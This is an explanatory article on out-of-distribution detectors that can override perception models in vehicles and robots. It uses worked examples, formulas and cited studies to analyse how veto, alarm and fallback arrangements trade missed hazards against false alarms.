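# Out-of-distribution detectors that override a perception model: false alarms suppressed against hazards missed

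## What the monitor does and why it can err in two directions

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that estimates how much a new input differs from the data used to train a machine-learning model. Engineers have proposed running such detectors alongside the perception models of cars, aircraft, drones and robots, with the power to overrule them. Suppose a car on a country road detects an object by radar less than four seconds from impact, and its camera network, a neural network trained to find people in images, reports a pedestrian. The detector, a second network, compares the same image with the camera network's training data and finds little that resembles it. The car must now either brake or keep going. The detector's result affects how much to trust the pedestrian report, but it doesn't establish whether a person is in the road.

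*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency-braking system, SMIRK, that works in roughly this way inside a driving simulator. If a second network flags the camera image as unfamiliar, the system cancels the braking. The paper's hazard analysis names two dangers: the car may fail to brake for a person (a "missed pedestrian"), or it may brake when it should not ("ghost braking"), for instance because the camera network has labelled a traffic cone or an animal as a person. Cancelling the braking is right if the unfamiliar object is an oddly designed cone. But if it is a child in a carnival costume unlike any in the training images, the camera network was correct, and cancelling the braking could kill the child. The second network may well return the same result in both cases.

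The camera network here is the *primary model*, the perception model whose output drives the system's action. The second network is a *monitor*, which runs beside the primary model and can overrule its output during operation. An input is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, when it is unlike the primary model's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the form of the data, such as new weather, new lighting or a different sensor, from changes in what the scene contains, such as a kind of object absent from the training images.

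Being out-of-distribution is also different from lying outside the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which a system's makers specify that it should work. For a system specified for daylight, the costumed child at noon is OOD but within the ODD. A night drive is outside the ODD even if the training images included night scenes. Training sets can contain many images from outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 runway images, intended for training landing aids, against the ODD for that task, only about 64 per cent of the images fell inside it.

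### From a score to a decision

A monitor of this kind computes an *OOD score*, a number for how unfamiliar the input looks, and flags the input if the score is above a *threshold* that its designers choose. Most research goes into the score, but a good score with a badly placed threshold can still make an unsafe system. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, point out that researchers usually grade a monitor by averaging over all possible thresholds. A good result suggests that a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that anyone can easily find it.

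The threshold matters because the scores overlap. Some real pedestrians get higher anomaly scores than some traffic cones, so no threshold separates all the people from all the cones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the camera network labels 100 images as containing a pedestrian, that 90 of them show a person and ten show something else, and that a flag from the monitor cancels the braking. With the threshold in the middle of its range, the monitor flags seven of the ten objects and four of the 90 people, so the car brakes needlessly for three objects and fails to brake for four people. A lower threshold might flag nine objects and twelve people, so the car would brake needlessly for one object and fail to brake for twelve people. A higher one might flag three objects and one person, so the car would brake needlessly for seven objects and fail to brake for one person.

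Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the designers need a score that separates the two groups better. No threshold in this design can save people the camera network never reported, because the monitor can only cancel braking, and none was triggered for them.

Had the designers let a flag trigger the brakes instead, the exchange would run the other way. Lowering the threshold would then produce more braking, with fewer people missed and more stops for nothing. (The share of real people among the 100 reports, 90 per cent, is the *base rate*: how often real hazards occur among the situations, or the alarms, under judgement. Whether a given exchange is worth making depends heavily on it.)

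### The monitor's errors and the car's errors

The phrase "false positive" causes a lot of confusion in this field because it has at least three meanings. Dario and colleagues use it for an object that a detector reports but that matches nothing real. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) use it for a valid input that the monitor rejected. For the whole car, it would naturally mean braking when nobody is there. Dang and colleagues add that some authors reverse the convention for monitors, so that "positive" means safe.

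A *wrong rejection* is a flag on an input that the primary model judged correctly. In the notation of Dang and colleagues, *f*(*x*) is the primary model's output on an input *x*, Ω(*x*) is the correct answer, and *m*(*x*) is the monitor's decision, with 1 for a flag and 0 for none. A wrong rejection occurs when *m*(*x*) = 1 although *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*). The monitor makes the opposite error when it fails to flag an incorrect output, so that *m*(*x*) = 0 although *f*(*x*) ≠ Ω(*x*).

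The errors that hurt people are those of the whole system, including the monitor. A *missed hazard* is a real hazard on which the system does not act, and a *false alarm* is an action, such as emergency braking, when there is no hazard. How the monitor's errors affect the system's errors depends on what the primary model reported and what a flag does. Without a flag, the car does what it would have done with the primary model alone, right or wrong, so the monitor can make a difference in only four cases.

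| In the road | Primary model reports | The flag is | Outcome if a flag cancels braking | Outcome if a flag triggers braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A pedestrian | A wrong rejection | New missed hazard | Car brakes, as it would have anyway |
| A person | Nothing | Correct | Missed hazard remains | Missed hazard averted |
| No person | A pedestrian | Correct | False alarm averted | False alarm remains |
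| No person | Nothing | A wrong rejection | No braking, as before | New false alarm |

Each design can add only one kind of error to those the car already makes, and it does so by wrongly rejecting a correct report. If a flag cancels braking, rejecting a correctly reported pedestrian causes a missed hazard, and if a flag triggers braking, rejecting a correctly reported empty road causes a false alarm. When the monitor fails to flag a mistake, the mistake remains but the monitor adds no new error. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests a monitor for a car's perception component, similarly penalises the monitored system for each error the monitor fails to detect and treats unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability.

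The table also shows that a correct flag can have no effect. In the second row, the camera network misses a person and the monitor correctly flags the image, but a monitor that can only cancel braking can't make the car brake. Two monitors with the same error rates on a test set could therefore have very different effects on the same car, depending on how each is allowed to change the car's response.

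A monitor can also be right that an input is unfamiliar and still be wrong to reject it. The image of the costumed child is unlike the training data, so the flag is accurate, but the rejection is wrong because the camera network had the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are safe and some familiar ones are dangerous. Some researchers have therefore moved to *model-error detection*, also called out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, which flags inputs on which the primary model is wrong, whether or not they are familiar.

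In a *veto arrangement*, a flag cancels the primary model's alarm. In an *alarm arrangement*, a flag itself triggers the protective action. In a *fallback arrangement*, a flag makes the system set aside the model's output and pass control to something else, such as a simpler controller or a person. *Availability* is the share of time, or of inputs, for which the system can do its job. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*: *safety gain* is the danger a monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful operation lost.

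Dario and colleagues apply the measures to runway images one at a time. An image counts as dangerous if the primary model makes any error on it. Safety gain is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the proportion of dangerous images it accepts, and availability cost is the proportion of safe images it wrongly rejects. These definitions assume that rejecting an image is safe. That may be reasonable for a landing aid with other instruments to fall back on. In the braking car with a veto, the same wrong rejection can lead the car to hit a pedestrian, so "availability cost" is a poor name for it.

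### Why perception networks have monitors

Independent safety components are older than deep learning, and the traditional kind is simple. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that must not collide with a human. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. No such rule exists for an emergency brake that must stop for pedestrians but only slow for other vehicles. A laser alone does not tell the two apart, stopping for every object would make the car far less usable, and nobody can define a coming collision in terms of raw pixel values. Designers therefore rely on statistical regularities in the data for both the monitor and the primary model, so the two are fallible for much the same reason.

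The primary model's own confidence may be a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. A classification network gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and it is *calibrated* when these scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers a calibrated network gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Studies have generally found that neural networks are overconfident, especially on unfamiliar input.

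*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) qualifies that finding. It compared three recent image networks with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on 97 shifted datasets derived from it. The recent networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs. As the distortions became more severe, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both groups. The older networks, already overconfident, became extremely overconfident, while the recent ones mostly became better calibrated. Adjusting the confidence figures in advance improved calibration on familiar images but could make it worse under severe distortion.

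Even good calibration would not be enough for a monitor, because calibration is a property of averages. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) observe that a predictor that returned the base rate for every input would be calibrated but would not indicate which answers are wrong. They also tested 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for a small classifier to use) on clear and artificially degraded satellite and aerial pictures. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 when the pictures were clear. At the third severity level of simulated cloud, the gap was 0.44 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery and 0.25 for general-purpose ones. At the highest level, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, and a rule for withholding low-confidence answers withheld almost none.

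Labelling land from above is a different task from spotting pedestrians, and real cloud may behave differently from simulated cloud. Object detectors also have a problem that classifiers lack. When a detector misses a person, it reports no box for them, so there is no confidence score to question. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use the term "silent failures" for cases in which a detector confidently returns nothing although people are present. The detector they studied found 64.3 per cent of the people in everyday photographs from COCO, a standard collection.

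Ordinary testing does not expose the problem well either. Developers usually split one dataset into training and test sets, so a good test result shows how a model performs on similar data. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, argued that such results reveal little about how a robot will perform in conditions absent from both sets. They also argued that monitoring during operation could trigger a handover to a less capable but safer system, or to a human operator.

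Researchers have proposed such monitors for a range of machines. Dario and colleagues monitor a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calibrates OOD scores to decide when a drone should give up its task and land. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) notes that landing can be dangerous too, since the fallback must not put the drone down on a busy road. Ferreira and colleagues add surgical robots and aircraft taxiing to these examples.

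The survey by Ferreira and colleagues divides the design of a monitor into five questions: which threats it should address, how to derive its requirements from the safety goals, how it detects failures, what happens after a detection, and how to evaluate it. Most of the research concerns detection. The survey reports that most mechanisms based on OOD detection produce many false alarms and many misses when tested on whether they catch the primary model's actual failures. It also reports that several methods did worse in an independent comparison than in the papers that introduced them. Much less research addresses what should happen after a detection. Most studies stop once the monitor raises a flag and do not investigate how the vehicle should respond.

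## Decide what a flag may do: cancel an alarm, raise one, or hand over control

Six rates determine how much each arrangement changes the vehicle's errors. On its own, the primary model misses a share *m* of real hazards and raises an alarm in a share *a* of harmless cases. (This *m* is unrelated to the monitor's decision *m*(*x*).) The other four rates are the shares of inputs that the monitor flags in each combination of situation and model output.

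| | Model raises an alarm | Model raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | *r*ₕ | *s*ₘ |
| No hazard | *r*ₙ | *s*ₙ |

Suppose, as an invented example, that *m* is 2 per cent and *a* is 1 per cent. In 10,000 encounters with a person in the road, the model reports 9,800 people and misses 200. In 10,000 harmless encounters, it raises 100 false alarms and correctly reports nothing 9,900 times. Suppose also that a fairly good monitor flags 3 per cent of the true alarms (*r*ₕ), 90 per cent of the false ones (*r*ₙ), 60 per cent of the misses (*s*ₘ) and 5 per cent of the harmless encounters in which the model correctly reported nothing (*s*ₙ).

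### Cancelling alarms or raising them

In a veto arrangement, the system can miss a hazard in two ways: the model fails to report it, or the model reports it and the monitor cancels the report. A false alarm survives only if the monitor lets it through. The combined rates are therefore:

misses = *m* + (1 − *m*)·*r*ₕ

false alarms = *a*·(1 − *r*ₙ)

In the example, the monitor cancels 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct reports, which is 294 people. Added to the 200 people the model missed, that makes 494 misses, or 4.94 per cent. The monitor also cuts the false alarms from 100 to ten, or 0.1 per cent. The veto more than doubles the misses because the 3 per cent applies to almost everyone in the road. The proportional increase would be larger with a better primary model. If the model missed only 0.5 per cent of people, the same veto would raise its misses about sevenfold.

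In an alarm arrangement, the system misses a hazard only if the model misses it and the monitor doesn't flag it. It raises a false alarm if either component does:

misses = *m*·(1 − *s*ₘ)

false alarms = *a* + (1 − *a*)·*s*ₙ

The monitor now catches 120 of the 200 people the model missed, leaving 80 undetected, a miss rate of 0.8 per cent. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless scenes that the model judged correctly. With the model's own 100 false alarms, the total is 595, or 5.95 per cent of harmless scenes.

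| System | Misses, as a share of hazards | False alarms, as a share of harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 1% |
| Veto, monitor as in the example | 4.94% | 0.1% |
| Veto, perfect monitor | 2% | 0% |
| Alarm, monitor as in the example | 0.8% | 5.95% |
| Alarm, perfect monitor | 0% | 1% |

The rows for perfect monitors show a limit that no research on detectors can move. The term that a veto adds to the misses, (1 − *m*)·*r*ₕ, is at best zero, so a pure veto can never reduce misses. The term that an alarm arrangement adds to the false alarms, (1 − *a*)·*s*ₙ, is at best zero too, so a pure alarm arrangement can never reduce false alarms. (The two columns have different denominators, and harmless scenes are usually far more common than hazards, so comparing the arrangements also requires a base rate and a price for each error.)

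Engineers suppressed alarms in this way long before neural networks. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses the investigation. A separate component measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded that warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The system still rated one of the two as healthy, even though its commands were not reaching the pumps, so the warning computer suppressed a true alarm. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false warnings, since a working control computer had more sensor data and could estimate the levels better, which is the usual reason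 for a veto.

### What each arrangement assumes about the unfamiliar

Letting a flag cancel an alarm makes sense only if most alarms on unfamiliar inputs are false. This might be true if the camera network's usual error is labeling odd cones and animals as people. For a flag to raise an alarm, unfamiliar scenes must be likely enough to be dangerous when the model has detected nothing, as they might be in a type of fog absent from the training data. An OOD score alone can't show whether either condition holds.

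The two assumptions conflict when a hazard is real but unusual. If the camera network reports the child in the carnival costume and the monitor flags the image, a flag that acts as a veto cancels the braking, while one that acts as an alarm makes the car brake.

A better OOD detector doesn't resolve the conflict. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that even a perfect detector can discard correct outputs and accept wrong ones. Suppose that 3 per cent of the people whom the camera network correctly reports look unlike its training images. A perfect OOD detector would flag exactly those people, so *r*ₕ would be 3 per cent, and a worse detector that missed some of them would make the veto safer.

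In 1997, a monitor aboard American Airlines Flight 903 contributed to an emergency by wrongly treating implausible data as proof of a fault. The Airbus A300 had gone into a series of stalls, and the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor was checking one of the avionics buses, the shared lines that carry data between instruments. Its designers had assumed that no A300 would roll faster than 40 degrees per second, so the monitor treated higher readings as a sign of a faulty bus. The readings were accurate, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the cockpit's electronic displays went blank for a while. Littlewood and Rushby observe that the monitor did what its designers had specified.

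### Handing over control

The monitor on Flight 903 took a component out of service, which is what a flag does in a fallback arrangement. In the general pattern Littlewood and Rushby describe, other systems ignore a component while its monitor signals an alarm, so a malfunction becomes a loss of function. That loss can itself be dangerous, and something else has to make up for it. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) mentions switching to an alternate system and restricting what the machine may do as possible responses.

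Statisticians study the first half of this arrangement, the decision to set an output aside, as *selective prediction*. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) traces it to Chow's rule, under which a classifier gives its most probable answer only if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise abstains. Two quantities describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the average loss on the accepted inputs. If every error counts the same, selective risk is just an error rate:

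coverage = P(no flag)

selective risk = P(model wrong | no flag)

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, one that gives no warning. Moving the threshold trades this risk against coverage, the share of inputs the system accepts. Designers can set the balance by assigning a penalty to each rejection, capping the risk or fixing the coverage, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best rule for each case.

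Neither number means much without the other, as the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows. Their network erred on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images. One monitor compared simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images (OOD), another looked for unusual values inside the network (model-error detection), and a third checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. Their results imply the following coverage and selective risk.

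| Monitor | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.2% |
| OOD | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Model-error | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| All three together | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images the network got wrong, but also 39 per cent of those it got right. The network was therefore only slightly more reliable on the accepted images than on the whole set. The OOD monitor alone did little better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random.

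Coverage also depends on conditions. When Dario and colleagues added the mildest of three levels of random noise to the images, the network was still right on 68 per cent of them, but the OOD monitor rejected 99.8 per cent. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable here because such corruptions are rare in practice. But a noisy camera is likely to stay noisy from one frame to the next, so the rate is acceptable only if the fallback can manage a whole landing.

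Selective risk leaves out what happens to the rejected inputs. To include them, let the fallback miss a share *b* of the hazards it receives and act needlessly in a share *c* of the harmless cases it receives. The error rates of the whole system are then:

misses = *m*·(1 − *s*ₘ) + *b*·[*m*·*s*ₘ + (1 − *m*)·*r*ₕ]

false alarms = *a*·(1 − *r*ₙ) + *c*·[*a*·*r*ₙ + (1 − *a*)·*s*ₙ]

In the running example, the monitor hands over 414 of the 10,000 hazards: 120 that the model had missed and 294 that it had reported correctly. It also hands over 585 of the 10,000 harmless cases. Suppose the fallback is a simpler system with a different sensor, which misses 10 per cent of those hazards and brakes needlessly in 5 per cent of those harmless cases. The combined system then misses 1.21 per cent of all hazards and raises false alarms in 0.39 per cent of all harmless cases. Both rates are lower than for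 the model alone. Neither a pure veto nor a pure alarm arrangement can lower both.

In the formulas, a fallback that never brakes (*b* = 1, *c* = 0) has exactly the veto's error rates, and one that always brakes (*b* = 0, *c* = 1) has those of the alarm arrangement. A fallback that examines the scene instead of always responding the same way need not be very accurate to be useful. In the example, it reduces misses if *b* is below 29 per cent and false alarms if *c* is below 15 per cent. But it has to reach those figures on the inputs that the monitor hands over, which may be much harder than ordinary traffic.

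### Why separately measured rates can't simply be multiplied

The same caution applies to every rate in these formulas. *s*ₘ is 60 per cent because the monitor flags 60 per cent of the people this particular model missed. A developer might instead test the monitor on other difficult images, find that it flags 60 per cent of them, and multiply the remaining 40 per cent by the model's miss rate. That gives the right answer only if the monitor also flags 60 per cent of the people the model misses.

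Reliability engineers met this problem in conventional software. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses pairs of programs in which a "primary" does the work and a "checker" looks for its errors. It also uses the term "coverage", but for the checker's detection rate when the primary has failed, which corresponds to *s*ₘ and not to the coverage of selective prediction. The paper shows that this rate has no definite value until one specifies the primary, or at least a range of possible primaries.

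They also warn against averaging the monitor's detection rates according to how many people appear in each condition. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 people in the road appear in daylight, where the model misses 1 per cent of them and the monitor flags 70 per cent of the misses. The other 2,000 appear after dark, where the model misses 6 per cent and the monitor flags 20 per cent of the misses. The model's overall miss rate is still 2 per cent. The average detection rate, weighted by people, is 60 per cent, which would leave 80 misses. But 120 of the model's 200 misses happen after dark. The monitor flags 24 of those and 56 of the 80 in daylight, so the true *s*ₘ is 40 per cent and 120 people remain undetected.

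Popov and Strigini's general result contains a correction for this. If *θ*(*x*) is the chance that the primary fails on input *x*, *C*(*x*) is the checker's detection rate for failures on that input, and *C̄* is the average of *C*(*x*) over all inputs, then:

undetected failures = *m*·(1 − *C̄*) − cov(*θ*, *C*)

When the checker is weakest where the primary fails most, as in the dark, the covariance is negative and increases the undetected failures. Its sign is generally unknown in advance, so leaving the covariance out doesn't give a safe bound.

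Littlewood and Rushby give a reason to expect it to be unfavourable. Some inputs are intrinsically harder than others, so a failure in one component is evidence that the input was hard and that the other component will fail too. We can't assume that two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands will fail together only once in a million, even if separate teams wrote them. Littlewood and Rushby also find a special case in which multiplying is legitimate. If one component is so simple that it may contain no faults at all, the chance that the system fails is at most the other component's failure rate times the probability that the simple one has a fault. A hard-wired reactor shutdown system might qualify, but an OOD detector can't, because its designers already know that it makes errors.

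An OOD monitor trained on the same images as the camera network may catch some of the network's errors and miss others. If the training images include no costumed children, the network may miss one, and the monitor may well flag the image, as it is designed to. But the network also fails on things its training set does contain, such as people who are small or half hidden behind cars. The monitor is unlikely to flag these errors because the scenes resemble the images it was fitted to.

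Separate data is also only a partial remedy. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks on small standard image sets and measured how often they failed on the same pictures. Even when the networks differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, their errors had a correlation close to 0.60. Suppose that the second component were another pedestrian network, that each network missed 2 per cent of people, and that either could trigger the brakes. Both would miss about four people in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but about 122 if the correlation were 0.60. Special training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the errors were still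 far from independent.

Even when a monitor has its own sensor, its effectiveness depends on the model it monitors. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that used laser measurements and could brake. They tested the network at successive stages of its training, running each trip until the car crashed or arrived, then replayed the trip to find out whether the monitor would have prevented any crash. Further training could make the network safer but the monitor less effective, because the remaining dangers were increasingly ones the monitor couldn't handle. In some cases the car as a whole became less safe. A developer who updates the primary model therefore can't carry over the old value of *s*ₘ.

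More recent results suggest that *s*ₘ can be very low for OOD monitors. Zimmermann and colleagues set several monitors to reject 5 per cent of the images in which a detector had found everyone. Three OOD methods that used the detector's internal features raised the share of people found in the accepted images from 64.3 per cent, the level expected from random rejection, to at most 65.5 per cent. Applying one of the methods to features from a separately trained vision network gave 65.2 per cent, so sharing the detector's features can't fully explain the weak results. A monitor trained on examples of the detector's misses, using both sets of features, reached 84.5 per cent. If *s*ₘ in the running example were 5 per cent, the same as *s*ₙ, the alarm arrangement would reduce misses only from 2 to 1.9 per cent, and false alarms would still rise to 5.95 per cent.

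*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor, and requires developers to analyse what could make both fail. If developers can establish this independence, they may treat the learned component as not safety-related and place the full safety requirement on the monitor. They would find this hard to justify for an OOD detector fitted to the primary model's own training images.

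The alternative is to measure the conditional rates directly, which takes a lot of data because the model's failures are rare. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example in which 100,000 test images contain only about 200 safety-related failures. If the monitor detects 85 of them, the observed detection rate is 42.5 per cent, but a developer who wants 99.99 per cent confidence can claim only about 30 per cent. The rate of needless flags is easier to test because correct outputs are plentiful, but a small trial still leaves considerable uncertainty. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios, which at 95 per cent confidence is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent. In the running example, an *s*ₙ of 3.6 per cent would raise the car's false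 alarms from 1 to about 4.6 per cent.

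## Weigh a missed hazard against a false alarm

In the running example, with 10,000 encounters of each kind, the veto made the system miss 294 more people and removed 90 false alarms. To judge that exchange, designers need to know how often each kind of encounter occurs and how much harm each error does. Safety engineers combine the two as *risk*, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity.

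ISO 26262, a standard for functional safety in road vehicles, splits risk into three factors. Engineers apply them to a hazard in a particular driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road at night. *Severity* is how badly people could be hurt, *exposure* is how often the situation arises, and *controllability* is whether someone can still avert the harm. eInfochips' *Automotive Risk Assessment with ISO 26262* gives scales of E0 to E4 for exposure and C0 to C3 for controllability. The three ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D, where D is the highest.

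These classes rank hazards without fixing how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that covers this analysis, also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A camera network can overlook a child in an odd costume without having a fault. Designers can still treat the three factors as quantities. Exposure goes into the base rate. Severity and controllability go into the expected harm of an error, which is the harm done if nobody intervenes multiplied by the chance that nobody does.

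Controllability varies between vehicles. In *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour*, Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster (2025) found that the driver was already braking when the collision warning came on in 76.6 per cent of the automatic-braking events they examined in Volvo and Renault trucks. They contrast this with an earlier study of passenger cars, in which drivers were already slowing down in 32.7 per cent of the more substantial events and never braked in 48 per cent. A missed hazard would probably do less harm in the trucks, though these figures don't show how many drivers would have stopped in time unaided. If a car with no driver misses a pedestrian, only the pedestrian can avert the collision.

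### False alarms as hazards

SMIRK's hazard analysis listed both ghost braking and missed pedestrians. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) lists discomfort, lost trust and a higher risk of rear-end collisions among the effects of needless automatic braking. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, includes tests for false activation in its rule on emergency braking. The controllability of needless braking depends mostly on the driver behind.

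The harm from a false alarm depends on how hard and how long the vehicle brakes. Grove, Atwood and colleagues (2016), in *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, collected data from 150 trucks fitted with one of two makers' systems. False activations of automatic braking lasted 0.1 seconds on average in one system and did not slow the truck. In the other, they lasted 0.29 seconds on average, with a deceleration of 0.15 g. An emergency stop on a motorway would be far more dangerous than either. City buses are a harder case because passengers may be standing, and Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, name harsh braking and lower acceptance as the consequences. A false warning does less harm than false braking. In the simulator experiment of *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, only 6.2 per cent of drivers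 braked when they received one.

### How people respond to repeated false alarms

A false alarm may also make people less likely to heed the next alarm, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to designers' "fail-safe" habit of setting thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Most alarms are then false, and operators come to respond late or not at all. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 per cent of patient-monitor alarms were false. Nurses in intensive care faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day and sometimes ignored them or switched them off. US health authorities have attributed deaths to the resulting fatigue.

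The evidence on drivers is less uniform. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed licensed drivers short dashcam clips. When every clip contained a hazard, a warning sound helped drivers locate it faster, even if the sound came a tenth of a second late. In a second experiment, half the clips contained no hazard and the sound sometimes played anyway. There, the sound did not measurably help drivers with the real hazards, whether it was right in 80 per cent of trials or 50 per cent. The task was easy, which left little room for improvement, and each session included at least 20 false alarms. Several earlier simulator studies used eight or fewer and found that drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. Song and Wolfe cite one in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system coped better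 when it missed something.

Drivers switch off systems that annoy them. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that in a group of Hondas with both lane-departure and forward-collision warnings, two-thirds had the lane warning turned off, but only one car had the collision warning off. The design of a warning matters as well as its accuracy. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) found lane systems switched on in 87 per cent of nearly 2,400 cars, against 51 per cent eight years earlier. In those eight years, manufacturers had replaced many of the beeps with vibrations and moved the off switch into a menu. Speed warnings were on in 71 per cent of cars where they were visual and 14 per cent where they were audible. A driver who is speeding gets a correct warning, so people evidently silence true alarms too.

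Automatic braking seems to provoke much less of this. IIHS found front crash prevention active in 96 per cent of cars, although many designs don't let drivers disable it. *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,021 Cadillacs, whose drivers left the braking functions fully on for 96 per cent of driving time. The systems acted about once in 10,000 miles and never acted in 44 per cent of the cars, so most drivers had little reason to complain. Surveys suggest that more drivers turn the feature off. CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows* reports that 34 per cent of British and 16 per cent of Australian drivers admitted turning off automatic emergency braking, though some may have done so only once.

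Switching the system off has the same effect as a veto on every alarm. If a share *d* of drivers would switch it off because of false alarms, and a veto would persuade all of them to keep it on, then the miss rate without the veto follows the earlier veto formula, with *d* in place of *r*ₕ. A veto that cancels 2 per cent of true alarms would therefore reduce total misses if it stopped more than 2 per cent of drivers from switching off, assuming that they meet hazards as often as other drivers. A pure veto can reduce misses only in this way, because the limit in the previous section applies whenever the system is running. The American figures leave little scope for such a reduction, since at most about 4 per cent of drivers had the braking off, for whatever reason, and a veto would have to persuade at least half of them to keep it on.

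### The break-even rule for a veto

Let *H* be the number of true alarms that the primary model raises over some period and *N* the number of false ones. A veto turns *H*·*r*ₕ true alarms into misses and removes *N*·*r*ₙ false alarms. It lowers the expected cost only if the added misses cost less than the false alarms it removes:

*H*·*r*ₕ·(cost of a miss) < *N*·*r*ₙ·(cost of a false alarm)

Dividing by the right-hand side gives the break-even rule:

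(*H* ÷ *N*) × (*r*ₕ ÷ *r*ₙ) × (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm) < 1

A slightly better monitor than the one in the running example might have *r*ₕ at 2 per cent and *r*ₙ at 90 per cent, which makes the second factor 1/45. If one alarm in ten is real, *H* ÷ *N* is 1/9, and the veto is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than 9 × 45 = 405 times as bad as a false alarm. If nine in ten are real, *H* ÷ *N* is 9, and that limit falls to 45 ÷ 9 = 5 times.

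| Real alarms, as a share of all alarms | Veto pays while a miss costs less than | Real alarms, as a share of those cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,455 false alarms | 1 in 4,456 |
| 1 in 10 | 405 false alarms | 1 in 406 |
| 1 in 2 | 45 false alarms | 1 in 46 |
| 9 in 10 | 5 false alarms | 1 in 6 |

The detector is the same in every row. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the veto is right in the first two rows and wrong in the last two. A car might move between rows in one trip, from a motorway where almost nobody walks to a crowded shopping street. Improving the camera network also moves the car down the table. If the network raises half as many false alarms, *H* ÷ *N* doubles and the break-even value halves. A veto that was justified before an update to the network can therefore become harmful afterward, even if *r*ₕ and *r*ₙ stay the same.

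The same reasoning applies to the arrangements in the previous section. Suppose the car has 1,000 harmless encounters for every hazardous one. Used as a veto, the earlier monitor then removes 90,000 false alarms but adds 294 misses, which is about 306 false alarms removed per extra miss. In an alarm arrangement, it prevents 120 misses but adds 495,000 false alarms, or 4,125 per miss prevented. The veto is therefore the best option if a miss is less than 306 times as bad as a false alarm, and the alarm arrangement is best if a miss is more than 4,125 times as bad. Between those two ratios, the car is better off with no monitor.

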